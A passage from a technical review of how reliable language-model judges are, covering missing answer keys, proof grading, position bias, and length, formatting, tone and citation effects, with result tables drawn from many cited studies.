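| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

The typical judge is less accurate than a program that accepts every comment. Gemini caught more invalid comments than any other judge, and its balanced accuracy is higher than the typical judge's. It also rejected the most valid comments, which is why Jain and colleagues present it as an example of a strong model that judges poorly. Gemini would be the better choice for a teacher who wants to keep bad advice from students.

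The task is difficult because the judge has to work out what the student meant the program to do, what it does instead, and whether the comment identifies the fault. A comment can also diagnose the fault correctly and then suggest a bad fix. The experts counted unnecessary explanations of the code as valid, so a judge couldn't correctly reject a comment just for being useless.

The judges disagreed widely about how good the feedback was. For Qwen Coder Plus, their estimates of the share of valid comments ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, while the experts put it at 92.8%. The reply format may explain some of the disagreement, because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match a comment. A simpler reply avoids that problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which had judges mark single answers to MMLU-Pro questions without the answer key, found only 19 unreadable verdicts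 among 413,581.

These rates come from one task and from models released up to 2025, so they don't necessarily apply to every judge working without an answer key. Exam-style questions seem easier to judge. On VerifyBench, where accepting every answer would score 50%, several judges scored between 75% and 80% without the key.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge without the answer key should do worst on questions it would get wrong itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer. The researchers dropped answers without a clear verdict, which left 1,036.

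Five of the six models then served as judges. Each marked the answers without a key, with its own answer as the key, and with a key written by a person. The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts for four of them, separately for questions that the judge had answered correctly and incorrectly:

| Judge | Its own answer was | No key | Own answer as key | Human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
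| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without an answer key, the judges agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance on questions the judges had themselves answered incorrectly. Giving GPT-4o a human-written key raised its kappa on those questions from 0.16 to 0.81.

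Comparisons along a row are safest because they use the same questions and answers. Kappa also depends on the share of right answers, which probably differs between questions that GPT-4o can and can't answer. This may be why GPT-4o with a human key appears to do better on the questions it got wrong.

A key doesn't have to come from a person, but it does have to be right. For questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of key, with these results across the five judges:

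| Key in the prompt | Kappa with the human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Human answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had checked | 0.61 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human answer, altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong key was therefore worse than none, mostly because it led judges to reject right answers. An irrelevant key did no harm. Occasionally a judge noticed that the key was wrong and marked the answer correctly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues would count that as an error because they measure whether the judge follows the key, while Krumdick and colleagues measure whether it reaches the true verdict. A developer who trusts the key will want a judge that follows it, but one who suspects errors in the key may prefer a judge that departs from it when it is wrong.

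Reference answers written by models can be wrong. MT-Bench includes reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 of these answers and found 15 that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was especially large when the judge had no answer key or used its own answer as the key, and it was smaller with a human key. Favouritism may be negligible when the correct answers are known. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) used Qwen3.6-Plus to mark answers from ten models, including its own. Two other judges re-marked the same 16,800 answers, and the comparison showed no significant bias towards Qwen models.

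### Judging proofs

A mathematical proof is harder to mark than a final answer because a correct proof may differ greatly from the reference proof. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested judges on 1,000 attempted proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. Experts had graded each attempt from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or 7 as a pass. The judge was given the problem, a reference proof and the attempt.

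Three cheap open models marked the full set. The published precision and recall figures imply roughly these counts:

| Judge | Good proofs passed (of 341) | Bad proofs passed (of 659) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 303 | 120 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 | 80.1% |
| Fails everything | 0 | 0 | 65.9% |

Gemma passed almost all the good proofs, but more than a third of the proofs it passed were bad. DeepSeek was stricter and rejected about a fifth of the good ones. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the experts also gave marks in between, so some of the wrongly passed proofs had fallen just short of the experts' pass mark.

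On a sample of 200 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%, about the same as the two better cheap judges. Judging the whole sample cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120b and $32.45 with Claude. The sample is too small to show which judge is best, and a single cheap judge's score typically varied by about two points from run to run.

The reference proof may be why the cheap models keep up with the leading ones. Grayzel cites a 2026 study by Naik and colleagues in which judges marked proofs without a reference proof, and the cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the leading ones.

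## How the order of the answers changes verdicts

Soon after researchers began using judge models, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* that swapping two answers could change which one won. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of that name by Thakur and colleagues), found that the effect varied with the judge, the task and how close the two answers were. Norman and colleagues give the flip rates from this early work as 25% to 50%.

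### Flip rates in 2026

Some judges now change their verdicts far less often when the order of the answers is swapped, while others still flip about as often as earlier judges did. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked whether more capable judges are also less sensitive to order. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They ran the eight judges on four test sets but tested the effect of order only on LLMBar. Zarei and colleagues had four judges choose the better of two news summaries.

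| Test set | Known answers? | Measured by | Flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Yes | Norman and colleagues | 2.0% to 38.0% |
| LLMBar | Yes | Yang and colleagues | 11.7% to 32.0% |
| MT-Bench | No, human votes | Norman and colleagues | 3.5% to 18.9% |
| News summaries | No | Zarei and colleagues | 24% to 53% |

Counting flips doesn't require a known answer, though a judge that sticks to its verdict may still be wrong.

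On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model flipped its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the answers were swapped, and the MiniMax models flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest MiniMax release had the 14.7% rate, so a newer version isn't always more consistent. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to flip less often (correlation −0.96). Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because every flip makes one of the two verdicts wrong. A judge with a mean accuracy of 90% can therefore flip on at most 20% of pairs.

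Most of Norman and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on JudgeBench, about 2% of the time compared with just under 4% on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues suggest that these two models are more stable on harder items. A simpler explanation is that JudgeBench isn't hard for them. They can identify the right answer in about 95% of its pairs, whereas the two chatbot answers in an MT-Bench pair may be about equally good.

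### Which slot benefits

If most flips favor the same slot, the judge has a position bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, the bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, although ties may have inflated some of the larger figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points, so models from the same company can differ widely.

Norman and colleagues predicted a bias below 5 points for three models with built-in reasoning. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, with a bias of 3.8 points, while GPT-5.4's was 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2's was 9.4. Because the researchers had switched off or limited the reasoning, these results don't show how biased the models are when they can reason at length.

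Those figures also leave out the direction of the bias. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, counted how often three judges picked the same slot in both orders when comparing summaries, again without known answers:

| Judge | Pairs affected by order | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
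| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three models favoured the answer in the second slot, but to very different degrees. Earlier studies more often found a preference for the first slot. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports one for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the first answer in most of the repeated trials on 21 of 29 questions. That count is evidence of position bias only if the better answer was equally likely to be in either slot, so the swapped pairs in *BayesJudge* are stronger evidence. Still, the two results suggest that the same model can favour different slots on different tasks.

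A model's lean towards the first or second answer can vary by task. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found this using swapped pairs from two political science studies. Swapping the order changed the same model's verdict on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in the other. The model favoured the second-listed statement by 3.6 percentage points in the former study but had almost no net lean in the latter. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B's lean also changed direction between two coding tasks. A correction based on the lean measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

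### Why close pairs flip most

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe a judge's choices with a standard model of paired comparisons and one extra term for order. If *p* is the probability that the judge picks the first answer, then:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = quality gap + *b*

The quality gap is how much better the first answer seems to the judge, and it is negative if the second seems better. The position bias, *b*, is positive if the judge favours the first slot and negative if it favours the second.

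A judge with *b* = 0.8 gives an evenly matched pair to the first slot 69% of the time. If one answer is right and seems better by 3, the judge picks it 98% of the time when it comes first and 90% of the time when it comes second. The table adds the flip rates, assuming that chance affects the two verdicts independently:

| Gap in favour of the right answer | Right when it comes first | Right when it comes second | Flip rate | Flip rate if *b* = 0 |
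|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better answer) | – | – | 57% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 55% | 46% | 39% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 12% | 9% |

The bias is the same in every row, but it affects verdicts less as the gap grows. The judge in the last column has no position bias but still flips, mostly on close pairs, because its verdicts on them are partly random. A biased judge with no randomness would flip only when the gap is smaller than the bias.

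Zhang, Meng and colleagues use the same kind of statistical model on a different scale. Converted to the formula above, their estimates of *b* are about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Excluding ties, these judges would pick the second of two equally good answers 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively. For Haiku to be more likely to pick the first answer, that answer would have to seem better by more than 4.7 on the formula's scale.

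Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the effect of closeness directly. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers were closer in quality. Each judge compared every pair in both orders:

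| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy version | Inconsistent pairs, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People, on a sample of 50 questions | 14.5% | 33.2% |

These figures include cases where the judge declared a tie in only one order, as well as changes due to chance. The human figures aren't directly comparable, because a different person judged each order and people disagree. But every judge became less consistent when the answers were closer. This matters for training, where a judge often compares several attempts by the same model.

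A judge can also say how close a pair is. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, had three judges decide which of two investment research questions would take an analyst more effort, and rate the margin from 1 to 3. They then swapped the order in 20,000 pairs:

| Stated margin | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
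| 1 (close) | 44% | 33% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 (clear) | 28% | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| 3 (very clear) | 5% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| All pairs | 21% | 14% | 11% | 7% |

The margin predicted well which verdicts would flip when the answers were swapped, although it is only the judge's opinion and the pairs have no known correct answers. When ranking the questions by difficulty, the researchers gave close calls less than a third of the weight of clear ones. When they recalculated the ranking using the verdicts from the swapped order, 95.4% of the questions kept their label of easy, medium or hard.

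### Order effects and random variation

Researchers can separate the effect of order from chance by repeating the same request unchanged. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 493 requests and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. About 1.4% of verdicts therefore changed by chance, compared with almost 9% when the order changed.

Some models' answers to the same prompt vary so much that an effect of order can't be distinguished from random variation. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested ten models on a related task, picking a label from a list, with the list in its original order and reversed. For six of the models, reversing the list changed significantly more answers than repeating the same prompt did. The other four had shown an order effect when the researchers removed the randomness from their output, but random variation hid it under normal settings. Three of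 those four changed their answer on 13% to 16% of items when given the same prompt again.

Norman and colleagues' repeated runs allow a similar comparison on JudgeBench. They report repeatability as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the judge picks each slot about half the time and rarely declares a tie, two runs would disagree 50% of the time by chance. Their observed disagreement rate is then (1 − alpha) / 2.

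| Judge | Alpha | Estimated change when repeated | Change when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 1.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 5.2% | 38.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 6.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The order of the answers appears to cause nearly all of Qwen's verdict flips. Chance could explain more than a third of MiniMax M2.7's flips. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on about eight of the 350 pairs, but repeating the same prompts would change about five verdicts, so any order effect is too small to measure here.

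On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the 17 judges, with an alpha of 0.992, and also the largest position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would give identical verdicts every time it saw the answers in the same order, so the two results are compatible, although Norman and colleagues call them a paradox. Taking the majority verdict from ten runs in the same order would not remove such a judge's bias. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who finds an alpha above 0.95 also check that the position bias is below 10 points.

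A model can be highly confident in a verdict that depends on presentation order. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label. On about 75% of the pairs where the verdict flipped when the passages were swapped, this probability was above 95% in both orders. Confidence was also nearly as high when the model picked the less relevant passage in both orders as when it picked the more relevant one.

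That seems to conflict with *FrontierFinance*, where the stated margin predicted flips well. The judges in that study were stronger models, and they gave the margin as part of their reply. Either difference could explain the contrast. A developer who wants to use a judge's confidence to find unreliable verdicts should first check whether it predicts flips on the same task.

### Possible causes inside the model

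Language models generally process each token using only the tokens before it, so a judge can draw on the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) lists this among several suspected causes of position effects in language models. Another is that attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, heavily weights the first few tokens of a text. A third is that common methods of encoding a token's position make recent tokens count for more.

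A judge could prefer the first answer because it favours early text, or the second because it favours recent text. These explanations fit the finding that judges lean in different directions, but they don't predict which way a particular judge will lean. Researchers have tried changing the one-directional rule, the position encoding and the attention weights, but according to *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, a substantial gap between positions remained.

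*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 41 judges to find the parts of the model involved in choosing between answers. Attention in these models is divided among many small units called heads. The researchers switched off the heads that seemed to contribute most to position bias, which reduced the bias by 33% to 54%. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one test set reduced the bias on others by 51%. This is good evidence that a small set of heads contributes to the bias, but it doesn't explain why those heads favour one position, and about half or more of the bias remained in the original tests.

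The judge might instead prefer a label, such as the letter "A", whichever answer it marks. In most prompts, each label stays with its position when the answers are swapped, so a preference for "A" looks exactly like a preference for the first answer. In *BayesJudge*, the prompt calls the first summary's author "Assistant A" and the second's "Assistant B", so Claude Haiku's strong lean could be towards the letter B rather than the second position. Villuri and colleagues' forced readings of the first token have the same ambiguity.

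Swapping the labels while leaving the answers in place shows whether a judge's preference follows the label or stays with the position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used a similar method with single answers, which a judge scored from 1 to 5 using a list that described each score. The list appeared in ten different orders, so that each score was in each place equally often. A judge that tended to give 4s regardless of their place in the list would still pick each place 20% of the time. The judges' choices departed from 20%, and different models favoured different places under the same prompts. Position can therefore matter apart from the label, at least in a list of scores. Label preference could still add to the effect when a judge compares two answers.

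### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to put the answers in random order. If two systems are equally good and the judge has *b* = 0.8, the system that always comes first wins 69% of comparisons. With random order, each wins 50% on average. But individual verdicts still depend on which answer came first, so random order is better suited to comparing systems than to deciding which of two particular answers to use in training.

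Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results stops the verdict from depending on which order happened to be used, but it takes twice as many judgments. If the judge names only a winner and its choice changes with the order, each answer gets half a point. If it gives probabilities, as in Subramanian's tests, the answer it chose with more confidence wins. Averaging probabilities works less well when the judge is more than 95% confident both times, as in most of the contradictory pairs in Yu and colleagues' tests, because a small difference in confidence then decides the winner.

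Balancing the order doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compared scores averaged over balanced list orders with scores from one fixed order. Balancing improved agreement with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and data set, mainly for the most biased judges. In the other four, the difference was too small to be clear.

Yu and colleagues treated flips as ties. They had human relevance grades for the passages, so they could also count how often the judge preferred the worse passage in both orders. These are their results on search queries from 2019. The last two columns show the accuracy with half a point for each flip and the accuracy on the remaining pairs:

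| Judge | Right twice | Flipped | Wrong twice | Flips count half | Flips left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 73.6% | 84.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 74.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 72.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 73.3% | 92.7% |

Excluding pairs where the verdict flipped makes every judge look much more accurate, and Qwen looks the most accurate. But Qwen also flipped most often, and when each flip counts as half correct, the four judges are almost equal. Excluding flips is useful if the developer can go without a verdict on up to 45% of pairs or send those pairs to a person. It ranks judges misleadingly unless the share of flips appears beside the accuracy.

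Yu and colleagues interpret a flip as a sign that the model judges the two passages equally relevant. But a strong enough position bias can also cause a flip, even when the model detects a difference. The judges flipped on nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an irrelevant one, which few people would rate as equally relevant.

A more precise remedy is to estimate *b* and subtract it. This needs more than one verdict on one pair, because a strong preference for the first answer could come from its quality or from its position. With both orders, the two can be separated. If *x* is the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), that an answer wins when shown first, and *y* is the log-odds that the same answer wins when shown second, then:

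quality gap = (*x* + *y*) / 2

*b* = (*x* − *y*) / 2

For the judge that picked the right answer 98% of the time when it came first and 90% when it came second, *x* is 3.8 and *y* is 2.2. The formulas then give the original gap of 3 and bias of 0.8. Real judges usually give only a verdict, so researchers have to estimate these probabilities from many pairs.

Cai and colleagues show that the order term *b* can sometimes be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose the judge compares three systems, with A shown before B, B before C, and C before A. The quality gaps cancel out around the loop, so the three log-odds add up to 3*b*. If a new system is always shown first and its rivals are never compared with each other, there is no loop, so its quality can't be separated from the effect of its position.

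Fitting an order term also gives different scores from averaging the probabilities. Suppose A is better than B by 1.5 and B is better than C by 1.5, so A is better than C by 3. For a judge with a bias as strong as Claude Haiku's, the averaged probabilities imply gaps of only 0.07 between A and B, 0.07 between B and C, and 0.31 between A and C. The first two gaps don't add up to the third, so no single set of scores fits all three comparisons. With *b* = 0.8 the mismatch is small, because the first two gaps add up to 2.63 and the third is 2.74. Averaging still identifies the better system in each pair, so the difference matters mainly for rankings based on many comparisons.

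Cai and colleagues tested their method on human preference data from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. When they swapped the order in only 5% of pairs, a model that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the version with an order term stayed stable. Zhang, Meng and colleagues found that including judge bias raised the average probability their model gave to unseen labels by about 71% in a simulation and 14% on real summaries. The larger gain in the simulation is unsurprising because its judge had a strong bias built in.

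Both methods use one order term per judge, which is unreliable if the judge's preference for the first or second answer changes with the task, as it did in *JEV versus LLMs*. In that case, a developer would need to estimate the term separately for each kind of question.

Other methods try to prevent or predict changes in the verdict when the answers are reordered. Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations in one order to predict whether the verdict would change in the other. An accurate classifier would let developers run the second order only when the verdict is likely to change.

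### Errors that survive a swap

None of these remedies corrects a judge that picks the wrong answer in both orders. The quality gap in the formula is the judge's own estimate, and removing the order effect doesn't make that estimate correct.

Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results give a rough idea of how common such errors are. Each flip accounts for one wrong verdict out of two, so:

wrong in both orders = 1 − mean accuracy − flip rate / 2

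| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Due to flips | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 19% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 1% | 3% |

These are estimates, because the accuracy figures and flip rates come from separate runs and some verdicts may be ties. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini are about equally accurate, but swapping the order of the answers would expose more than half of GPT-4o-mini's wrong verdicts and only about 38% of Llama's. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about three quarters of the wrong verdicts would stay the same after a swap. Some of Claude's verdicts probably count as wrong only because JudgeBench's labels are mistaken.

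An error that persists when the order of the answers changes can come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. It can also come from a feature of an answer, such as its length, that stays the same regardless of order.

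## How length and formatting change verdicts

Judges often pick the longer of two answers. A judge may use length to break a tie between two correct answers, choose a wrong answer because it is longer, or choose a longer answer because it is more complete, as it should. People call all three length bias, but only choosing the wrong answer lowers accuracy on items with known answers.

### When the wrong answer is longer

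To find these errors, researchers can split the test pairs by whether the right answer is the longer or the shorter one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the difference in accuracy:

length bias = accuracy when the right answer is longer − accuracy when the right answer is shorter

A judge that is right on 85% of the pairs where the correct answer is longer, and on 65% of the others, has a length bias of 20 points. If the two groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 75%, which doesn't show the bias. The same can happen with a judge's JudgeBench score, because the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers have nearly the same average length.

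*One Bias After Another* (2026) applied this split to reward models, using right and wrong solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The longer solutions were rewrites, made with a prompt that required at least two to three times the length and the same final answer.

| Reward model | Right answer longer | Right answer shorter | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 49.5% | +34.2 points |
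| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 75.2% | −7.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 84.9% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 81.2% | −25.0 points |

Only DeBERTa, the oldest of these models, favoured long solutions. The others made more mistakes when the correct solution was the long one, so a bias against length can cause errors too.

The researchers then tried to remove the length signal from inside the models. AllenAI's accuracy on long right answers rose to 75.5%, and its accuracy on short ones hardly changed. DeBERTa's two scores became almost equal, but both were about 46%, which is no better than guessing, apparently because it had little besides length to go by.

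There is less evidence of this kind for judge models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

The mix of answer pairs in a test set can also hide the problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* studied judges that compare answers about images and tend to prefer the more informative answer, which is usually longer. In the original test set, that answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would have scored about 68%. When the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

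### Padding and elaboration

Another approach is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether the judge chooses it over the original. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with 23 chatbot answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list, then put the reworded copy in front of the original list. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each chose the repetitive version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 chose it in 8.7%.

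Judges from 2026 mostly punish padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this with material from CALM, a catalogue of twelve judge biases with a test for each. The padding test has 500 mathematics and science questions. For each one, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that both reach the correct result, one clearer than the other. CALM pads only the less clear answer, but Lukassen and colleagues also padded the clearer one. The table shows how many percentage points the padded answer's share of verdicts rose or fell:

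| Judge | Less clear answer padded | Clearer answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |

CALM's original test could hardly show whether the 2026 judges penalize padding, because they had already rejected the less clear answer in nearly every pair. Its results alone would therefore suggest that these judges ignore padding. The prompt included an instruction to disregard length, but padding also makes an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be fair.

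In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took answers made of plain statements and added to each statement a clause that sounds authoritative but has no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every pair whose answers had the same content. When the extra text was obvious filler, the model preferred the shorter version.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (unrelated to the two earlier papers of that name), found that models differ in which way they lean. He ran five judges in 2025 on 50 answers, each paired with a rewrite that was meant to add detail but no new facts. The average length was 64 words for the originals and 178 for the rewrites. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

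| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Told to analyse step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so Claude's preference for short answers may be due to chance. Llama's preference for long answers is less likely to be.

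Soumik also tested whether the judges could identify the more complete answer. He cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and paired each with the full version. The judges chose the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. This was the correct choice, but a judge biased towards long answers would have chosen the same way.

### Why the results disagree

Studies from 2026 give very different pictures of how strong length bias is:

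| Study | What the judges compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench answers as written | Correlation between length difference and verdict | At most 0.0103 |
| Zarei and colleagues | News summaries as written | The same kind of correlation | About 0.25 |
| Yang and colleagues | LLMBar answers with a fixed string added | "Verbosity bias" score | 0.547 for the weakest judge, about 0.13 for MiniMax |
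| Soumik | An answer and its expansion | Net preference for the longer one | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Xu, Zeng and colleagues | The same statements, plain and elaborated | Share of verdicts for the elaborated one | 100% for GPT-4o-mini |

The type of added text explains some of the differences, because some judges favor elaboration but mark down obvious padding. Yang and colleagues added a generic string. They give no formula for their score, so it may count verdicts that moved in either direction. Their weakest judge was right on only 46% of LLMBar pairs, and a judge that inaccurate may change its verdict after almost any edit.

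Correlations between length and verdicts on answers as written have a different weakness because they mix bias with quality. If better answers tend to be longer, even a perfect judge's verdicts will correlate positively with length.

The two correlation studies still conflict. Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become small, at least with their prompt. But GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b served as judges in both studies, so progress in the models can't explain the gap. The MT-Bench figures are also suspiciously low. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative, yet 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If their calculation reversed the verdict for the swapped order but not the length difference, a real length preference would cancel out. It isn't clear from their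 paper whether this happened, so these correlations are weak evidence that length no longer matters.

### Formatting, tone and citations

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. He paired 50 plain prose answers with versions of the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Averaged over both orders, the net preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred markdown in every pair they showed it.

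Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the choice is mostly a matter of taste. The models' preferences also varied by subject. Claude chose markdown for every mathematics answer but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose.

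These figures don't show how many errors formatting causes, because no pair has a well-formatted wrong answer and a plain right one. LLMBar comes closer to such a test, since its wrong answers are often the more polished ones. When Soumik told Claude to analyse the answers step by step, its accuracy on 200 LLMBar pairs rose from 74% to 87%, and its net preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from declaring fewer ties, which count as errors on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, the same instruction reduced Claude's ties from 24% of verdicts to 4%. The instruction also made GPT-4o favour longer answers, so it doesn't reliably reduce bias.

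Tone can matter even more. In the CALM tests, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing their conclusions. When the clearer answer had the emotional tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. Decision models like those Subramanian tested reacted in much the same way, with a typical one choosing the clearer answer 42% of the time instead of 99%. Both answers are still correct, but an angry rewrite is probably less clear, so human judgments of the same pairs would be needed to tell how much of this is bias.

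Invented citations had a similar effect. Adding one to the better answer lowered its share of verdicts from the 2026 judges by 32 to 39 points, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly favoured answers with citations. Marking an answer down is reasonable if the judge detects that the citation is fake, so the drop is hard to call a bias without a test that uses real citations.

In another CALM test, the verdict should change because GPT-4-Turbo has replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense while keeping the correct result. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the nonsense in 35 of 100 cases beyond what chance would explain, and the 2026 judges did so in 2 to 10. A test that records only whether the final result is correct would miss these failures.

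### Telling bias from quality

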